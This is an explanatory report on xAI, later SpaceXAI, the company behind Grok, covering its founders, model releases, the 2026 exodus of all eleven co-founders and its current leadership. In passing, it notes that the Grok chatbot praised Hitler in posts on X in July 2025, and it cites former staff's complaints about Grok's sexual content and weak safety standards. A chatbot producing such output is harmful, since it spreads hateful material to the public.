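# Who built and runs Grok: xAI's product and engineering leadership

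## The company that makes Grok and the people who founded it

Grok is a family of artificial intelligence models, and the chatbot built on them, from a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 as xAI. The models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and write prose and computer code. Musk took the name Grok from a verb in Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand something deeply. People use the chatbot on its own website and phone apps, inside the social network X (formerly Twitter) and in Tesla cars. As of early December 2026, the newest model was Grok 4.7, released on 21 September.

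Outside developers pay to use the Grok models in their own software through an API. Grok Imagine generates images and video. Companions, such as Ani, are animated characters in the Grok app that users talk to as if to a person. Grok Build, a coding tool that programmers run from the command line, appeared in May 2026. Since about 1 December 2026, Grok Build has also been the new name of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX bought for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August. Macrohard, which Musk announced in August 2025, is a project to have AI agents do the work of a whole software company.

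The human data team and the system prompt both shape how the chatbot behaves. The team's members, whom xAI calls AI tutors, write and grade examples for training Grok. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that xAI gives the chatbot before any user's message.

### Owners and names

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). The public heard of it on 12 July, when xAI described itself as separate from X Corp., the social network's parent, but promised to work closely with X and Tesla.

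The separation ended after less than two years, when xAI bought X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion and Musk said the two companies' futures were "intertwined", according to Fortune (2026). The deal valued xAI at $80 billion. X had mattered to the chatbot from the start, both as a way to reach users and as a source of text. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, put X's archive at more than a trillion posts, with 500 million more added each day. Musk told Isaacson, his biographer, that he had recognised the value of this data only after buying Twitter.

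SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) linked the purchase to Musk's plan for data centres in space. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that sceptics also saw a simpler motive, which was that xAI needed enormous sums for chips, electricity and buildings, and SpaceX could help provide them.

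xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Five days later, a user on X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* that Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." By late October, the legal terms on the company's website gave its name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, of Austin, Texas. All eleven co-founders had left by the end of March 2026, when the company was still called xAI.

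### The eleven co-founders

Musk chose Igor Babuschkin as his first engineer before xAI existed. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Musk was talking to AI researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had picked Babuschkin to lead it. Babuschkin had worked at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. Musk recruited him personally but told Isaacson that he would run the company himself.

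Isaacson also reports that Musk gave Babuschkin and the team their first instructions in April 2023, setting three goals. The first was a bot that could complete a programmer's code. The second was a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT series, with algorithms and training data that would ensure political neutrality. The third was an artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human ability, that could reason and would take truth as its guiding principle. Musk admitted to Isaacson that he was starting far behind OpenAI on chatbots.

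Babuschkin later said that he and Musk found they shared a vision and then recruited like-minded engineers together. The list xAI posted on its website in July named twelve men, including Musk. Metz and McBride noted that a majority had worked at Google or DeepMind in some capacity. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, was an adviser, not a founder.

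In its launch statement, xAI (2023) credited the group collectively with a long list of earlier research. The papers' author lists show who worked on what. Some of the research concerns how to train neural networks. Jimmy Ba devised Adam with Diederik Kingma in 2014. It is a rule for adjusting a network's internal numbers after each batch of examples, and Metz and McBride called the paper describing it the most-cited in artificial intelligence. Batch normalisation and layer normalisation keep the values inside a network within a workable range, which makes training faster and steadier. μTransfer lets engineers tune the settings of a training run on a small, cheap model and then use them on a large one.

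Other items on the list are systems. AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II, AlphaCode wrote programs for coding contests, Inception recognised objects in images, and Minerva solved problems in mathematics and science. Many people worked on AlphaStar and on OpenAI's GPT-4, so those entries in the table show only that the person contributed.

| Co-founder | Previous employer | Known work before xAI | Responsibility at xAI |
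|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | AlphaStar, AlphaCode | Chief engineer |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Adam, layer normalisation | Research and safety |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Transformer-XL (a language model with a longer memory for text) | |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Infrastructure |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | AlphaStar | Pretraining |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | | Musk's operational deputy |
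| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | AlphaStar | |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Inception, batch normalisation, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) | |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | Autoformalisation (turning ordinary mathematics into machine-checkable form), Minerva | Reasoning |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | μTransfer | Mathematician |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind, University of Toronto | Research on how the size of training batches affects learning | Image generation |

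### How they divided the work

Early job titles reveal little about who led the work. In November 2023, *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) listed Musk as chief executive and Birchall as chief financial officer. It listed the engineers and researchers below them mostly as co-founders or members of the technical staff, with no teams or ranks. Yang was listed only as a mathematician. Nordeen, who had been a technical program manager at Tesla for nearly four years, had the same title as people with long research records.

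Most of the responsibilities in the table come instead from news reports written as the founders were leaving, and describe each founder's last role at the company. Nolan listed Ba as responsible for research and safety, Wu for the reasoning team and Kosic for infrastructure. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reported that Babuschkin was chief engineer and Kroiss was in charge of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from raw text), and called Nordeen Musk's "right-hand operator". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Zhang oversaw the image generation product. Zhang cannot have had that job at the outset, because Grok could not make images until August 2024, and at first it used Flux, a model from another company, Black Forest Labs. xAI released its own image model, Aurora, that December.

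Babuschkin's job also changed. In a farewell message in August 2025, which Verdict summarised, he wrote that he had created "many of the foundational tools" for launching and managing training jobs. He later oversaw engineering across infrastructure, product and applied AI, which made him the closest thing the company had to a head of engineering under Musk. Musk replied publicly, "We wouldn't be here without you" (SiliconANGLE, *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company*, 2025).

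There was no permanent layer of management between Musk and the engineers. In *xAI*, an organisation chart from November 2025, Wayt described Musk's direct reports as often changing. They included several senior engineers, as well as advisers from his other companies. Wu and Zhang had risen that year, and Nordeen was in effect Musk's chief of staff.

### Grok-1

xAI introduced its chatbot on 3 November 2023, less than four months after announcing that the company existed. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) called it a very early beta, "the best we could do with 2 months of training". The team had first trained a prototype, Grok-0, with 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. By xAI's account Grok-0 came close to LLaMA 2, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on standard tests while using half the training resources. Two months of work on reasoning and coding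 then produced Grok-1.

Grok-1's largest gain over Grok-0 was in coding. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Grok-0 scored 39.7%, Grok-1 scored 63.2%, and GPT-4 scored 67%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Grok-1 scored 73%, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

Models sometimes do well on such tests because the questions were in their training text. To guard against this, xAI's staff also hand-graded three of the models on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, published after xAI had collected its training data. Grok-1 scored 59%, Anthropic's Claude 2 55% and GPT-4 68%. xAI ran the comparison itself, but the result is believable partly because it is unflattering. The new company had roughly caught up with the second rank of models but was still behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March.

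xAI's team wrote its own system for training and running models on top of three existing tools. Kubernetes manages programs across large numbers of machines, Rust is a programming language that catches many errors before a program runs, and JAX is a library for the mathematics of machine learning. The team built the system to cope with hardware failures. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) that must stay in step, so a loose cable or a faulty memory chip in one machine can stop all the others. The engineers built systems to detect each kind of failure immediately and handle it automatically, and they chose Rust because a small team had little time for maintenance.

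xAI released more detail on 17 March 2024, when it published the model's weights (its learned parameters) and code for anyone to use. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quoted the accompanying description of a "mixture of experts" model with 314 billion parameters. In this design, only some parts of the network work on any given piece of text, so about a quarter of the weights, or some 79 billion, are active at a time. Willison also noted that xAI had disclosed little about the training data, saying only that the model was trained on a large amount of text and not tuned for any particular task.

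The launch post is signed "the xAI Team" and names no individual. Babuschkin's work on training tools and Kosic's leadership of infrastructure are the closest thing on record to individual credit for Grok-1.

### The API, Colossus and Grok 3

Grok-2 followed in August 2024, and xAI opened the API on 21 October. Until then, Grok had mainly been a feature for paying X subscribers. The API let other companies build on Grok, which put xAI in direct competition with OpenAI for business customers. No founder is recorded as responsible for the API.

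xAI's larger project in 2024 was a computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus. The city's chamber of commerce announced the plan in June. Construction took 122 days, and the centre was fully operational in December. It drew up to 150 megawatts, and xAI brought in 14 portable gas-powered generators while it was still working out an electricity agreement with the city. Kosic, the founder who had run infrastructure, left for OpenAI in the middle of 2024, at about the time the plan became public, so he cannot have had much part in the construction.

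Grok 3, released on 17 February 2025, was the first demonstration of what the Colossus cluster could do. Colossus held around 200,000 GPUs by then, and Musk said that xAI had trained Grok 3 with ten times the computing power of its predecessor. Grok 3 also introduced a "Think" mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Wu's reasoning team worked in this area. Another new feature, DeepSearch, searched the web and X and wrote up what it found.

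xAI claimed that the reasoning version beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a test drawn from a mathematics competition for American school students. An OpenAI employee objected to the chart. For Grok 3 it included a score that xAI had obtained by running each question 64 times and taking the most common answer, and for the OpenAI model it gave only single-attempt results. The objection is a fair one, since repeated sampling usually raises a score, and it leaves the claimed lead over OpenAI unproven. It does not touch the broader change: in November 2023 xAI had compared itself with GPT-3.5, and fifteen months later the argument was about whether it had passed OpenAI's current reasoning models.

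### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after the chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X. Alongside it, the company released Grok 4 Heavy, a higher-performance version for subscribers paying $300 a month, and again claimed to lead its rivals on benchmark tests. xAI added Companions to the app the same month. Babuschkin's last day at the company was 13 August.

Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives the newer model some of the older one's abilities at much lower cost. Musk argued that AI companies generally do this to each other. His testimony did not establish which versions of Grok had benefited, or by how much.

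## How all eleven co-founders came to leave

Three of the eleven co-founders left xAI one at a time between mid-2024 and August 2025. The other eight left in the first three months of 2026, around the time SpaceX bought the company.

| Co-founder | Left xAI | Reason stated or reported | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 (reported 28 June) | Move to a rival | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | | |
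| Igor Babuschkin | 13 August 2025 | To fund AI safety research and start-ups | Babuschkin Ventures, then River AI |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health | |
| Tony Wu | 10 February 2026 (announced) | "Next chapter" | |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 (announced) | To rethink "the big picture"; reported tension over model performance | |
| Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | | |
| Zihang Dai | Week of 9 March 2026 | | Epochal |
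| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 (announced) | Reported blame for weak coding tools | Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | Late March 2026 (reported 25 March) | | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 (reported 28 March) | | |

Accounts of Wu's exit differ by a day. Nolan placed it on Monday 9 February, but Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, put the announcement early on Tuesday. A post made around midnight would fit both accounts. Pohlen's date comes from AI Directory, a website that compiles industry news. The date fits a report that he ran Macrohard for sixteen days, if the count starts on 11 February, when Musk announced the project's new team.

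Reporters also disagreed in mid-March about how many founders were left, partly because some counted Musk as a twelfth. A count by name shows that nine of the eleven had left once Zhang was gone, leaving only Kroiss and Nordeen.

### Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin

Fortune (2024) reported Kosic's exit on 28 June 2024. He returned to OpenAI. Szegedy left in February 2025. Two departures in almost two years were not unusual for an AI laboratory.

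Babuschkin's exit drew more attention because he was the chief engineer and explained himself at length. In a post on X on 13 August 2025, he recalled his first meeting with Musk, when they talked for hours about AI and agreed that the world needed a new kind of AI company. He wrote that he felt "like a proud parent" driving away after leaving a child at college, according to Techeconomy. Musk publicly thanked him for helping to build the company.

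Babuschkin credited his decision to a dinner with Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They discussed how to build AI systems safely so that children could flourish. Babuschkin said he would start an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures, to support AI safety research and back start-ups whose AI systems "advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe", according to SiliconANGLE.

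Babuschkin's post came five weeks after Grok praised Hitler on X. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, had resigned in July, and Verdict noted that xAI's head of legal, Robert Keele, had also recently left. Babuschkin said only good things about xAI. His choice of AI safety as his next cause suggests that Grok's failures may have troubled him, but he did not say so.

Babuschkin Ventures appears not to have announced any investments since. Babuschkin's main work has been River AI, a company he incorporated in Nevada on 20 April 2026. On 11 August, Axios (2026) reported that River AI had raised $1.1 billion in a round led by the investment firms General Catalyst and AMP PBC. The chipmaker Nvidia also took part. Forbes had reported in May that Babuschkin meant to put in up to $100 million of his own money, according to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep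 their own*.

River AI sells companies an API for adapting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and runs the machines itself. It offers two methods. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which costs far less than retraining the whole model. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that led to success. Babuschkin wants businesses to own models trained this way instead of renting general-purpose ones. The business is closer to the training tools he built at xAI than to the safety fund he described when he left.

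### The February reorganisation

Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure the next month, and Ba, who oversaw research and safety, followed within a day. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes both farewells. Wu wrote that it was time for his "next chapter". Ba wanted to "recalibrate" his "gradient on the big picture", a joke from his own field, where his Adam method uses gradients to determine which way to adjust a network.

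Ba also thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". But The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that Ba resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance.

Musk presented a new structure to staff on Wednesday 11 February, telling them, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." He then posted the meeting on X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) listed four teams: one for the Grok chatbot and its voice product, one for coding, one for Imagine and one for Macrohard.

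Later reports identify two of the leaders, both co-founders. Zhang ran Imagine and Pohlen ran Macrohard. The Information, a technology news site, noted in a chart of SpaceX and xAI executives that both had taken on bigger roles. It last updated the chart on 27 February, a day after Pohlen left.

Macrohard then stalled. It faced established competitors, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and by 16 March it was reportedly on "pause" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

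### The March staff review

On Friday 13 March, the Financial Times reported that Musk had sent managers from SpaceX and Tesla, whom it called "fixers", into xAI to audit its staff. According to Babu's (2026) summary of the report, *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*, they reviewed individual employees' work and dismissed several whose work they judged inadequate.

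*Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*, Il Sole 24 Ore's fuller account of the same report, explained that the review concentrated on the data xAI used to train its models. The managers saw poor data as one cause of the delay in xAI's coding tools. A model learns to program from examples, so weak examples can limit it however many chips a company owns. By then, Claude Code and Codex had won over much of the software industry, while few businesses were paying for xAI's equivalent.

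Dai left the week the report appeared. Zhang announced on X on 12 March that he was leaving. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Musk had blamed Zhang for the problems with the coding product and taken away his main duties, and that Zhang then told colleagues he was going. Zhang was best known as the head of Imagine, so the blame suggests that his enlarged role in February included coding.

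That same Thursday, Musk wrote in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up. He added that Tesla had once gone through something similar. SpaceX had announced its purchase of xAI 38 days earlier.

The Next Web judged that Musk's admission had also strengthened a lawsuit against him by some Tesla shareholders. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI in January, and the shareholders accused Musk of breaching his fiduciary duty by steering Tesla's money into his own private company.

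xAI was hiring while it cut. Musk apologised on X to the "many talented people" whom the company had turned down in earlier years, sometimes without an interview, and said he would go back through the old applications. Recruiters were already contacting rejected candidates, often with better pay than before.

The last two co-founders to leave, Kroiss and Nordeen, had both reported directly to Musk. According to a TechCrunch article carried by VibeHub, Business Insider reported on Wednesday 25 March that Kroiss had told people he was leaving, and later reported that Nordeen had left that Friday. The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* noted that the badge marking Nordeen as an xAI employee had disappeared from his X profile.

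Zhang, Dai and Kroiss, three of the co-founders who left in March, announced a start-up together on 24 November 2026. The company, Epochal, builds AI to forecast events. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Zhang had invested $100 million of his own money.

Questions about the past are hard to use for teaching a model to forecast, because the web already contains the answers. Epochal's first product, Time Portal, addresses this by showing an AI agent the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past 30 years and setting the agent's clock and software to the same date. Epochal tested it on 347 questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Its agents answered while the questions were still open, then again weeks later through Time Portal. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98,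 which is evidence that Time Portal recreates past conditions faithfully but doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate.

### Resignations and dismissals

Three of the eleven exits were plainly resignations. Kosic took a job at OpenAI, Babuschkin left to start a firm, and Yang stepped down because of his health.

Zhang's case is the closest to a dismissal. If the Financial Times's sources are right, he chose to leave only after Musk had taken away most of his job. Babu's article describes "co-founders", in the plural, as "pushed out", which would include Dai, but gives no details of how Dai left. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*, called both departures resignations.

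Wu and Ba announced their own departures, so they probably resigned. However, Musk wrote that the reorganisation "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", and Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, noted that he did not specify whether those exits were voluntary. Szegedy, Pohlen, Kroiss and Nordeen also left, but reports do not establish who made the decision.

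### Explanations for the exits

Musk presented the turnover as a result of reorganizing xAI, which he argued had grown and needed a new structure "to improve speed of execution". He also told staff in February that some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones, according to a New York Times report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited.

This explanation could account for Wu and Ba, who left just before Musk announced the four teams. It fits Pohlen and Zhang badly, because Musk had given both men larger jobs in the reorganisation and both left within about a month. Pohlen's project was on hold soon after he left, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to speed up work. The explanation also cannot account for the three founders who left before 2026.

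The Financial Times's reporting points to pressure over results. Musk was frustrated with the coding tools and with Companions, which had not held users' attention as he had hoped. Employees complained that the upheaval was hurting morale, and researchers were leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out or because rivals had offered them more. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, but Musk himself conceded in March that the coding tools could not compete with Claude Code or Codex. Pressure over results is the best explanation for Zhang's exit, a likely one for Ba's, and a reasonable guess for Kroiss's and Nordeen's.

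Former employees gave The Verge, a technology news site, a different reason. One said that many people at xAI had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and its lack of safety standards, and a second agreed about safety, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. These complaints are stronger evidence about the mood among staff than about the founders, none of whom has publicly given Grok's safety record as a reason for leaving. But founders have reasons to keep quiet, such as friendships and valuable shares, so their silence does not rule out the explanation. Knowing the reason would matter most in Ba's case, because safety was part of his job.

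Some of this is ordinary turnover in an industry where skilled researchers are scarce. Meta has reportedly offered packages of up to $300 million over four years to keep its best people, and OpenAI lost several senior figures, including its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023. Kosic's move fits this pattern. But Nolan considered the scale of the exits at xAI unusual even by the industry's standards when only six founders had left, and five more left within seven weeks. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok also left after the SpaceX purchase, some for Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines.

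Money probably made leaving easier. Curry predicted in February that more founders would cash in stock options that the merger had made highly valuable. Zhang put $100 million into Epochal, so he, at least, had no financial need to stay, although the source of that money is not public. His wealth does little to explain the timing of his exit, which came after Musk had reportedly stripped him of his main duties.

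## Who runs Grok's models and products now

Musk replaced the departed co-founders mainly with managers from SpaceX and, later, engineers from Cursor. He still heads SpaceX's AI unit, where his most senior deputy is Michael Nicolls, an executive from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Most of the other known appointments were made in one reorganisation in April 2026, so the evidence for several posts was almost eight months old by early December.

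### The chain of command

Nicolls, then senior vice president of Starlink, became xAI's president in April 2026. Until then Musk had at times managed dozens of people directly. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described a memo in which Nicolls told staff that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors. He named new leaders for training, data, computing and products, with immediate effect. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), an organisation chart updated on 7 May, showed Nicolls in charge of xAI, and online references still listed him as president in early December.

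The leaders Nicolls named presumably report to him, although the company has not published its reporting lines. Bloomberg saw an internal chart in May. By then, more than a dozen of Musk's allies from Tesla and SpaceX, including Starlink, were running engineering, product and finance at xAI, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s Raid*, which summarised Bloomberg's report.

Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, was helping to oversee xAI's operations. That is evidence that she helps run the business, but not that she directs research or decides what Grok does. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, had taken over xAI's books. He had already been supervising xAI's own chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, who left in April. xAI had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025 and burned an estimated $14 billion in cash. SpaceX therefore had good reason to watch xAI's spending closely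 before selling shares to the public in June.

Michael Truell, co-founder and chief executive of Cursor, joined this group when SpaceX bought his company in August. Online references list him as chief product officer of the AI unit, but the title, its starting date and its scope are unconfirmed. If the title is accurate, Truell is probably responsible for the chatbot as well as Cursor's coding tools. He would also be in charge of Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two former Cursor engineers who have led Grok's product team since April.

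### Training data

Jack Garabedian took over the human data team in June 2026. He replaced Diego Pasini, whom Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described as a "college-aged engineer" who had been at xAI for a year and a half. Pasini had also led Grokipedia, the Grok-written online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. It is unclear whether Garabedian took over Grokipedia too.

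The team's hundreds of experts train Grok in subjects such as finance and science. The team was once much larger. In September 2025, when data workers made up xAI's biggest division, the company laid off 500 of them. Garabedian had been at SpaceX since 2021, and Daily Tribune (2026) reported that he had worked on customer operations and on Starlink's deployments in Ukraine. His known experience is in operations, not AI research, which may suit the post, since much of the work is keeping a large group of people to a consistent standard. Musk also had reason to want a trusted manager there, because the reviewers he sent into xAI in March had blamed poor training data for the delay in its coding tools.

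Nicolls put Matt Monson, director of Starlink software, in charge of data at xAI in April, two months before Garabedian arrived. Monson's job is wider than Garabedian's because the examples that AI tutors write are only a small part of what a model learns from. Most of the rest is text, code and images gathered in bulk. Garabedian may report to Monson, but no published account confirms or rules this out.

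### From pretraining to release

Devendra Chaplot became head of pretraining in the April reorganisation, a month after he joined xAI. He had been a researcher at Facebook and Thinking Machines. Kroiss, the co-founder who had the job before him, had left weeks earlier.

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which can continue a piece of text, into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. Nicolls gave this work to Aditya Gupta, except for the coding model's post-training, which he assigned to Beibin Li, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta. Xuhui Jia, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Yukun Zhu became joint leaders of training for image and video models.

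Aman Madaan took charge of what the memo called "model factory and tooling", the software and data pipelines that the other teams use to train and improve models. Babuschkin was best known at xAI for similar work.

Nicolls chose another SpaceX engineer, director of software engineering Daniel Dueri, to run computing infrastructure. Nicolls considered the training performance of xAI's computers "embarrassingly low" and wanted Dueri's team to improve it significantly within two months. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Better software can reduce the waiting and get more training out of the same hardware, so a software engineer is a natural choice for the post. Whether Dueri met the target is not public.

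Jake Palmer became head of physical infrastructure in April. Around September, The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reported that Musk had replaced several leaders of the team building SpaceX's data centres with people from the rocket and satellite businesses. The changes followed concerns about civil engineering. It is unclear whether Palmer was among those replaced.

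No executive has been publicly identified as approving Grok models for release. Milich and Ginsberg's team puts finished models into the products, which is separate from deciding that a model is ready. As head of the unit, Musk can presumably make or overrule that decision.

The April appointments divided the work fairly clearly between people with a background in AI research, who took over model training, and SpaceX engineers, who took over data and computing. The person above all these teams came from Starlink.

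Some experienced xAI researchers also stayed. In June, 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026) named seven of them: Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao, Ze Liu, Jie Huang, Bill Yuchen Lin, Zhuoran Shen and Yingru Li. The Chinese article, about AI engineers who stood to profit from SpaceX's share sale, described them as core engineers but not as heads of teams.

These researchers' xAI shares had become SpaceX shares, which were much easier to sell after the company went public in June. According to the same article, more than 4,400 current and former SpaceX employees became millionaires on paper. Some of the researchers may have left once they could sell, so a list from June is weak evidence of who remained in December.

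### How Cursor's people came in

Milich and Ginsberg left Cursor for xAI in March 2026, before SpaceX had any claim on Cursor. Musk hired them to report directly to him. FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion* interpreted the appointments as a sign that he wanted the rebuilt company to have engineers who had already made AI tools that professional programmers used every day. xAI's founders had mostly been researchers. A month after they joined, Nicolls put Milich and Ginsberg in charge of the whole product team.

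Under a deal announced on 21 April, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November, about half the purchase price (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

xAI's weakness in coding explains much of that willingness to pay. xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to write software with Grok, but Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some of Musk's own staff avoided it. Some SpaceX engineers found Grok less effective than rival tools, and some people inside xAI were using Anthropic's Claude. These accounts came from unnamed employees, but they match what Musk had conceded in public in March.

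The two companies began working together before the purchase. Wayt, Bratton and Woo reported in *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount* that within weeks of the April deal, Cursor employees were visiting xAI's offices to meet its staff. The companies also trained Grok 4.5 together. When SpaceX announced on 16 June that it would go ahead with the purchase, it said it had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months". Truell, then 25, wrote that he was excited to join SpaceX "to build useful AI", The National (2026) reported. SpaceX paid in its own shares, which had begun trading four days before the announcement.

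In early August, Cursor's managers told employees at an all-hands meeting that SpaceX's acquisition of the company could close by the end of the following week, and discussed what would happen to the brand, according to Kay in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears*. The deal closed on 14 August. Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX and joined its AI unit.

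Musk spoke to Cursor's staff by video on the day SpaceX announced it had completed the purchase. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that he told them the AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. He contrasted the unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he considered dominant in their industries. Gizmodo noted that the account came from five anonymous insiders and interpreted it as Musk telling his new employees that he was counting on them to catch up.

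That reading fits the appointments. By August, Musk had put two Cursor engineers in charge of xAI's products and bought Cursor itself. However, no list of new posts has been published since the purchase. Truell is still listed as Cursor's chief executive. SpaceX has not announced roles in its AI unit for Cursor's other founders, including Aman Sanger, so it is unclear whether they work on Grok's models, Cursor's product or both.

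### Who leads each product

| Product | Latest known lead | Date of evidence | Earlier leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app and voice | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | April 2026 | None public |
| API and business tools | None public | | None public |
| Grok Build | Michael Truell, as head of Cursor (inferred) | August 2026 | Guodong Zhang and Manuel Kroiss (Grok's earlier coding tools) |
| Grok Imagine | Milich and Ginsberg for the product; Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu for model training | April 2026, before the November layoffs | Guodong Zhang |
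| Companions | None public | | None public |

**Consumer app and voice.** Nicolls's memo gave Milich and Ginsberg responsibility for Grok Voice, Grok Imagine and "Grok Main", which appears to be the company's name for the chatbot. xAI did not publicly name the leader of the chatbot and voice team it formed in February. The company restructured the Grok team again in May and laid off ten more people, so Milich and Ginsberg's duties may have changed since April.

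There is no good evidence that X's head of product is in charge of Grok, although many people use the chatbot on X. Business Insider described no role for X's product chief in the April structure, which put Milich and Ginsberg in charge of the chatbot. The head of product may still influence where Grok appears on the social network.

**API and business tools.** The API has had no publicly identified leader since it opened in October 2024. It depends on the product team and the engineers who keep the models running, so Milich and Ginsberg may share responsibility for it with Dueri. Truell would be another candidate if he is chief product officer, since Cursor already sold AI tools to professional programmers.

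**Grok Build.** Reports differ on who ran coding at xAI before Cursor arrived. The Financial Times's sources said Musk blamed Zhang for the weak coding tools, but Business Insider identified Kroiss as the leader of Grok Code. Both could be right if Zhang had overall responsibility and Kroiss managed the work, or if Kroiss took over when Zhang lost his duties in March. From April, Beibin Li was responsible for improving the coding model, and Milich and Ginsberg then led the wider product team.

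The company has not announced who runs the combined product, but Truell is now the most likely leader because Cursor itself has taken the Grok Build name. Whoever runs it has to deal with SpaceX's rivals as well as SpaceX's engineers, since Cursor also offers models from other companies. OpenAI announced in August that it would stop supplying Cursor, citing contract violations by Musk's companies, and reversed that decision on 2 December.

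**Grok Imagine.** Zhang oversaw Imagine until March 2026. Bloomberg Law listed Haotian Liu, who worked closely with him, among the other prominent departures at that time. By April, xAI had also cut part of the Imagine team. That month, Nicolls assigned the product work to Milich and Ginsberg and the model work to Jia and Zhu.

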